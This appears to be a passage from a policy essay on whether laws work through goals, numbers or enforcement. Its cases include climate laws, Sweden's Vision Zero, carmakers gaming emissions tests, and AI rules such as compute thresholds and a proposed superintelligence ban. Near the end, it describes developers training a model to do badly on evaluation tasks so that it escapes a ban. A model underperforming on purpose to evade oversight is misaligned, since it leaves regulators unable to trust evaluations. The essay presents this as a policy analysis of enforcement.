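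Weak enforcement cannot be the whole explanation, because firms reduced their storage under the same regulators that tolerated bad notices. The two duties probably had different results because they affect a firm's finances differently. A firm must protect every customer record it keeps, may have to delete it on request and could lose it in a breach, so keeping fewer records saves money. Making tracking easy to refuse mostly loses money for a site that depends on advertising. This fits the earlier argument that expensive precautions need penalties more than cheap ones do.

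Legislation may settle the dispute over AI training instead of the courts. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make clear that developers can rely on legitimate interest when they train models on personal data. That would reduce the legal uncertainty that Meta and OpenAI faced. It could also weaken regulators' ability to demand changes like those Meta made, depending on which safeguards the final text requires.

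Researchers could test the enforcement explanation by comparing consent notices over time in two countries with similar websites, where only one regulator starts fining sites that hide the refusal button. If notices improved much more in the country with fines, and more visitors there refused tracking, that would suggest that weak enforcement caused the earlier failure. If sites instead found new ways to discourage refusal, the sceptics' explanation would be better.

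## Do laws that set goals work better than laws that adjust numbers?

Few researchers have directly tested whether laws that set goals achieve more than laws that adjust numbers, as Meadows's ranking implies. One reason is that most laws do both. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 committed the country to an 80 percent cut in emissions by 2050, required a limit on emissions for each five-year period, and created a committee of experts to report on progress. Even if the Act reduced emissions, researchers couldn't tell from Britain's record alone which part was responsible.

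Governments also tend to adopt ambitious goals where voters already support them, just as companies tend to sign commitments they already planned to keep. Voters who support climate targets also buy electric cars and accept higher fuel taxes, so emissions in their countries would probably fall faster than elsewhere even without a target.

Studies of laws can also measure only stated goals, whereas Meadows ranked the goals that systems actually pursue. Evidence that a stated goal achieves nothing is therefore weak evidence against her ranking, but it matters to a government deciding whether to pass a law that sets goals.

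### National climate laws and emissions

Climate policy offers the best measurements, because nearly every country has climate laws and emissions records. *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) covers 1,092 laws in 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. It estimates how a country's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output changed after each new law, controlling for lasting differences between countries, worldwide trends, the weather and the business cycle. Emissions per unit of output were 0.78 percent lower for each law passed in the previous three years and 1.79 percent lower for each older law.

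We can't tell from this average whether laws that set goals work better than laws that adjust numbers, because it counts a law that set a national target the same as one that taxed fuel. Eskander and Fankhauser separated acts of parliament from executive orders, many of which they called "primarily aspirational". Each older act was associated with a reduction of about 2.5 percent, and each older order with a reduction of 0.3 percent, which could be due to chance. Goals without much legal force may therefore achieve little, though orders differ from acts in other ways, such as how easily the next government can cancel them.

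They also estimated that a law cuts emissions by 2.4 percent in the long run where the rule of law is strongest and by 0.3 percent where it is weakest. The gap comes from how they set up the calculation, so it is not strong evidence that enforcement matters. They multiplied each law by the country's rule-of-law score, so a country scoring 0.9 was bound to show nine times the effect of one scoring 0.1. This model explained no more of the variation in emissions than one that counted every law equally.

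In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) searched the emissions records of 41 countries for sudden falls compared with a control group, then checked which of about 1,500 policies governments had introduced or tightened within two years of each fall. They found 69 large falls and matched 63 of them to at least one policy. The method could not detect small or gradual reductions, so policies that weren't matched to a large fall may still have reduced emissions.

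About 70 percent of the matched falls coincided with two or more policies. In the buildings sector, falls that coincided with a ban or phase-out averaged 32 percent when the government combined it with other policies and 13 percent when the government used it alone. Taxation, which in this study included carbon taxes, fuel taxes and emissions trading, was the only instrument that did about as well or better alone than in combination in every sector.

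This may still be consistent with Meadows's list, which puts taxes at the bottom and rules such as bans seven places higher. A new tax also creates an incentive, which she counted as a rule. Only a change in the rate of an existing tax is clearly a parameter, and Stechemesser and colleagues analysed new taxes and increases together. Their averages also include only policies that coincided with a large fall in emissions, so they do not show how often a tax fails. The OECD's *What works* (2025), which draws on the same research, reports that carbon pricing has not consistently cut emissions from electricity in developing countries, partly because prices were too low.

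The two studies do little to confirm or refute the ranking. The first did not separate goals from numbers, and the second compared instruments such as taxes, bans and subsidies but did not test whether a national target made them work better.

### What a target adds to other policies

The closest study to a direct test is *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026). It examined 3,917 policies from 43 countries between 2000 and 2022 to test whether policies did more to cut emissions in countries that also had a long-term emissions target. The study distinguished absolute targets from relative ones. An absolute target is a cut from the level of a past year, usually 1990. A relative target is a cut compared with a forecast or with the size of the economy, so a country can meet it while its emissions rise.

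Targets without policies to support them had no detectable link with emissions. In countries with an absolute target, the estimates imply that 100 policies were associated with about 14 percent lower emissions per unit of output. In countries without one, the figure was about 1 percent, which could be due to chance. Relative targets also seemed to help, but only about half as much.

On these figures, a goal makes other policies work better but does nothing alone. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues suggest that a credible target shapes long-term expectations and helps attract investment. A company deciding whether to build a coal plant that will run for 40 years cares about the carbon tax in 2050 as well as today's, and only a target gives it any idea of what the later tax might be.

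The countries with absolute targets may also have had more determined governments. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between countries, but not for rising public support, which could have led a government both to adopt a target and to enforce its policies more strictly. The 14 percent figure could therefore be too high for a country that adopts a target reluctantly.

Interviews give some idea of how targets lead to other changes. Ireland's climate law created an independent council to report each year on the country's progress. According to LSE's *Climate Change Laws of the World*, the council's evidence was key to justifying a higher carbon tax and an end to subsidies for burning peat and coal. The goal therefore worked by changing tax and subsidy levels. LSE's *Impacts of climate framework laws* (2024), based on 73 expert interviews in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand,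 found that such laws had improved climate policymaking but that their effect on emissions was harder to assess. ClientEarth's *Navigating Net-Zero* (2021) warns of problems when legislatures do not set firm numerical interim targets.

### Sweden's goal of no road deaths

In October 1997, Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that eventually nobody should die or be seriously hurt in road traffic. The policy also gave the people who design roads and vehicles much of the responsibility for safety, on the principle that drivers will always make mistakes and an ordinary mistake should not kill anyone. Vision Zero was an attempt to change both a goal and the thinking behind it, which are changes Meadows ranked near the top.

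Road deaths in Sweden fell from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019, or by 59 percent. Great Britain started with almost the same death rate and had numerical targets for reducing casualties, but no national goal of zero deaths. Its road deaths fell from 3,599 to 1,752 over the same period, or by 51 percent. Sweden stopped counting suicides as road deaths in 2010, so the real gap is a little smaller than eight percentage points. Cars and emergency medicine improved in both countries, which probably explains much of the fall in each. Two countries are too few to show whether Vision Zero caused the rest of Sweden's improvement.

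The goal also took a long time to have much visible effect. Sweden had aimed for no more than 270 road deaths in 2007, but 471 people died that year. Deaths fell faster once the country had done more of the practical work, such as putting cable barriers down the middle of busy rural roads to keep drivers from drifting into oncoming traffic. Swedish evaluations found that deaths fell by roughly three-quarters on the rebuilt roads.

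Officials also added speed cameras and lowered many speed limits. A speed limit is a parameter, but a small change in speed can save many lives. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson estimated that deaths vary with roughly the fourth power of average speed. By that estimate, a 5 percent drop in average speed would reduce deaths by about 19 percent (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

Vision Zero may have mattered most when officials had to choose between projects. An agency that mainly wanted faster traffic could have spent the same money on wider roads, and would have had less reason to accept lower speed limits. The goal made roads safer only through specific measures, such as building barriers and enforcing speed limits, which fits the climate evidence.

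### How carmakers met the test but not its purpose

European limits on car emissions show how firms can meet a numerical target without achieving its purpose. Until 2017, regulators relied on laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that helped expose Volkswagen's cheating, compared official carbon dioxide figures with fuel use on the road. The following figures combine its estimates of the gap with the official averages for new cars.

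| | 2001 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official emissions, grams per km | 170 | 120 | −29% |
| Extra emissions on the road | 9% | 42% | |
| Emissions on the road, grams per km | 185 | 170 | −8% |

Most of the reduction in carbon dioxide emissions recorded in official tests did not occur on the road. Some of it came from legal ways of preparing a car for the test, such as choosing tyres that roll more easily. The economist Mathias Reynaert found in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (2021) that carmakers responded to the EU's carbon dioxide standard by adopting new technology and gaming the test, but not by selling smaller cars.

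The gap was worse for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The limit for new diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre, but when the ICCT measured a small group of them on the road in 2014, they emitted about seven times that on average. From September 2017, new models also had to pass an emissions test on ordinary roads. At first, regulators let them emit up to 2.1 times the limit in this test, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. In later measurements, diesel cars approved under the new test polluted far less than earlier ones. The looser limit, tested on the road, therefore achieved more than the stricter limit had when it applied only in a laboratory.

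This result partly supports Meadows, because regulators got better results by changing the information they received rather than lowering the limit. It also supports the view that enforcement matters most, since the better information made it harder to break the rule unnoticed. We would expect this result under either explanation, so the car data cannot distinguish between them.

In one case, a number in the carbon dioxide rules mattered a great deal. In 2020 the EU began phasing in a stricter average target of 95 grams per kilometre. A manufacturer had to pay €95 per car sold for every gram its average exceeded its own target, so a company that sold a million cars and missed by five grams would owe €475 million. Official average emissions had risen for three years but fell by 12 percent in 2020, and the share of new cars that plug in rose from about 3.5 percent to 11 percent.

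Several governments increased their subsidies for electric cars that year, so the target was not the only cause. The target did change what carmakers sold, but many of the new cars were plug-in hybrids, which emit much more on the road than in the test if their owners rarely charge them. The old gap between test results and road emissions therefore still reduced the benefit.

### Goals written into company law

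In the climate and road cases, governments set goals for themselves. Governments can also try to change companies' goals, which is closer to what Meadows had in mind. More than 30 American states have passed constituency statutes, which let company directors consider the interests of employees, customers and local communities as well as shareholders. Many states passed them in the 1980s and early 1990s, when people feared hostile takeovers would lead to factory closures.

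*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined how directors used this freedom in more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in states with these statutes. These sales can put jobs at risk, and directors can bargain over the terms, so they had a reason and an opportunity to protect employees. The directors negotiated higher prices for shareholders, and often benefits for executives, but almost never obtained meaningful protection for anyone else.

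The study had no comparison group of sales in other states, but it found so little protection that the effect could hardly have been large. A sale is a hard test, though, because shareholders are watching closely and the directors may be about to leave. The statutes also only allowed directors to consider the workforce, without requiring it. Employees could not sue a director who ignored them, and shareholders still elected the board.

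A public-benefit corporation has a stronger duty. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. But only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce this duty. A company can also give up the status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024.

OpenAI's business became a public-benefit corporation in October 2025, controlled by a nonprofit foundation that appoints and can remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over the change because OpenAI began as a charity, and they attached conditions before agreeing not to oppose it. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation can require safeguards and stop a model's release.

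These conditions are much stronger than a constituency statute because they impose a duty, give a committee the power to act on it, and let two state officials object if OpenAI breaks its commitments. Their weakness is that the committee belongs to the organisation it oversees. At first, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would often have to weigh a safety objection against a product they had helped to plan.

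The conditions did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face nine months later, although the committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release. It is also unclear whether the conditions contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause some training that August. If minutes showed that the committee demanded the pause and that executives worried about sales had opposed it, that would be good evidence that a goal in a company's charter can change an expensive decision. But the new structure probably made little difference if the committee learned of the pause only after executives had decided on it.

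### Where current AI rules act

Most AI laws include several levels of Meadows's list, so it is easier to sort their separate parts.

| Part of a law | Where it acts | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Parameter | 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act, 10²⁶ in SB 53 | Determines which developers have the strictest duties; effect on how they train models unknown |
| Penalty cap | Parameter | $1 million per violation under SB 53 | No reported penalty on a frontier developer |
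| Disclosure duty | Information flow | New York's audits of hiring software | Students found audits from 18 of 391 employers |
| Prohibition | Rule | The EU's ban on social scoring | Hard to measure, because nobody counts the systems that companies decided not to build |
| Approval before release | Rule | China's filing process for public chatbots | An employee described a company changing its model to pass |
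| Required purpose | Goal, if the company really pursues it | The safety duty on OpenAI's directors | Unclear |

A rule's place in the ranking does not predict these results well. New York's disclosure duty ranks six places above China's numerical pass marks for chatbots, but the pass marks probably had more effect, because a company could not release its chatbot without meeting them. The ranking fits the results better if China's whole procedure counts as one rule, since approval before release is a constraint and the pass marks are only its details, but that classification was made after the results were known.

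Computing thresholds show how much can depend on a number set in a law. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (a number the model learns) and each token of text (a word or part of one). A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the EU AI Act, its developer would face the duties for models that pose systemic risk, unless it persuaded the European Commission that the model did not pose such risk. California's SB 53 would not apply to the developer because of that model alone, but training it on 12 percent more text would put it over California's threshold too.

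A developer cannot stay under California's threshold by splitting training into stages, because SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer could still stay under it by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A bigger problem is that training may become more efficient. If reaching the same abilities takes a third as much computing each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take about 7 × 10²⁵ next year, and a new developer could build it without coming under the law. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, while in California a state department can recommend a change but the legislature has to make it.

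The amount a developer owes depends on whether a penalty applies per day or per violation, as well as on its size. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. A developer that deployed a model in breach of the bill would owe at least $1 million a day. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. A single breach that continued for a year would cost at least $365 million under the Senate bill and might cost only $1 million under SB 53.

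For the developer in the earlier deterrence example, which gained $20 million by skipping its tests, that difference could decide whether it obeys. If regulators were certain to catch it, the daily fines would add up to more than the gain after three weeks, while California's penalty would never exceed it. But with only a 5 percent chance of detection, even a full year of fines, totaling $365 million, would have an expected cost of about $18 million, slightly less than the gain.

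### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, more directly targets what the AI industry is trying to build. It has not become law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach human level.

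The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

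In Meadows's terms the bill is a rule, but its supporters hope it will remove one of the industry's goals. A developer that builds superintelligence first might earn enormous profits. If the law worked, building it would end the company, so investors would have no reason to fund the attempt. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, had endorsed the bill.

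The ban would work only if someone could recognise a forbidden system. The bill also prohibits any AI with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and the first one listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors had said today's models can automate such research. By their own description, the ban would cover models that companies already sell. The list also includes the ability to deceive people, which a prosecutor could find in many existing chatbots.

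A supporter could answer that the bill is meant to do this, because waiting until a model is clearly superintelligent would be too late. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so someone would have to decide which ones it covers. If prosecutors could charge almost any large developer, the new department would in practice set the rule by choosing what to enforce.

Developers could evade a precise definition. Suppose the department gave each model 100 difficult tasks and prohibited any model that matched human experts on 90 of them. A developer could stop at 89, or train its model to do badly on a few of the tasks, much as carmakers prepared cars for laboratory tests. The department could enforce a ban if it had tasks that developers could not predict and access to the models they use only internally. Otherwise, it would have to rely on companies to report themselves.

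A national ban also would not apply to foreign developers. The bill would make international agreements and export controls part of American policy, but Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. The prospect of a foreign company building the banned AI first would give American developers a reason to lobby for repeal, as energy companies lobbied against some climate laws.

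### Level, enforcement or both

In the most useful comparisons, one element changed while the others stayed roughly the same. Diesel cars became much cleaner after Europe improved its test for nitrogen oxides but kept the same limit. American states allowed company directors to pursue wider goals but gave no one the power to enforce them, and directors kept bargaining for shareholders. These cases suggest that how high a rule ranks on Meadows's list matters less than whether someone can detect a breach and act on it.

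Enforcement is only part of the explanation. Climate policies seem to have achieved more in countries with an absolute target, and Sweden's goal probably influenced which roads its engineers rebuilt. A goal gives officials a reason to notice and replace a poor rule, even one that is perfectly enforced. That benefit takes years to appear, which is one reason studies of sudden changes can miss it.

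A combination of three things therefore explains the results best: a goal for officials to aim for, numbers large enough to change what is profitable for a firm, and a realistic way to measure what the firm does. Measurement looks like the most urgent of these for AI, because a legislature can raise a fine in a single vote but can't create a dependable test for dangerous abilities just by passing a law.
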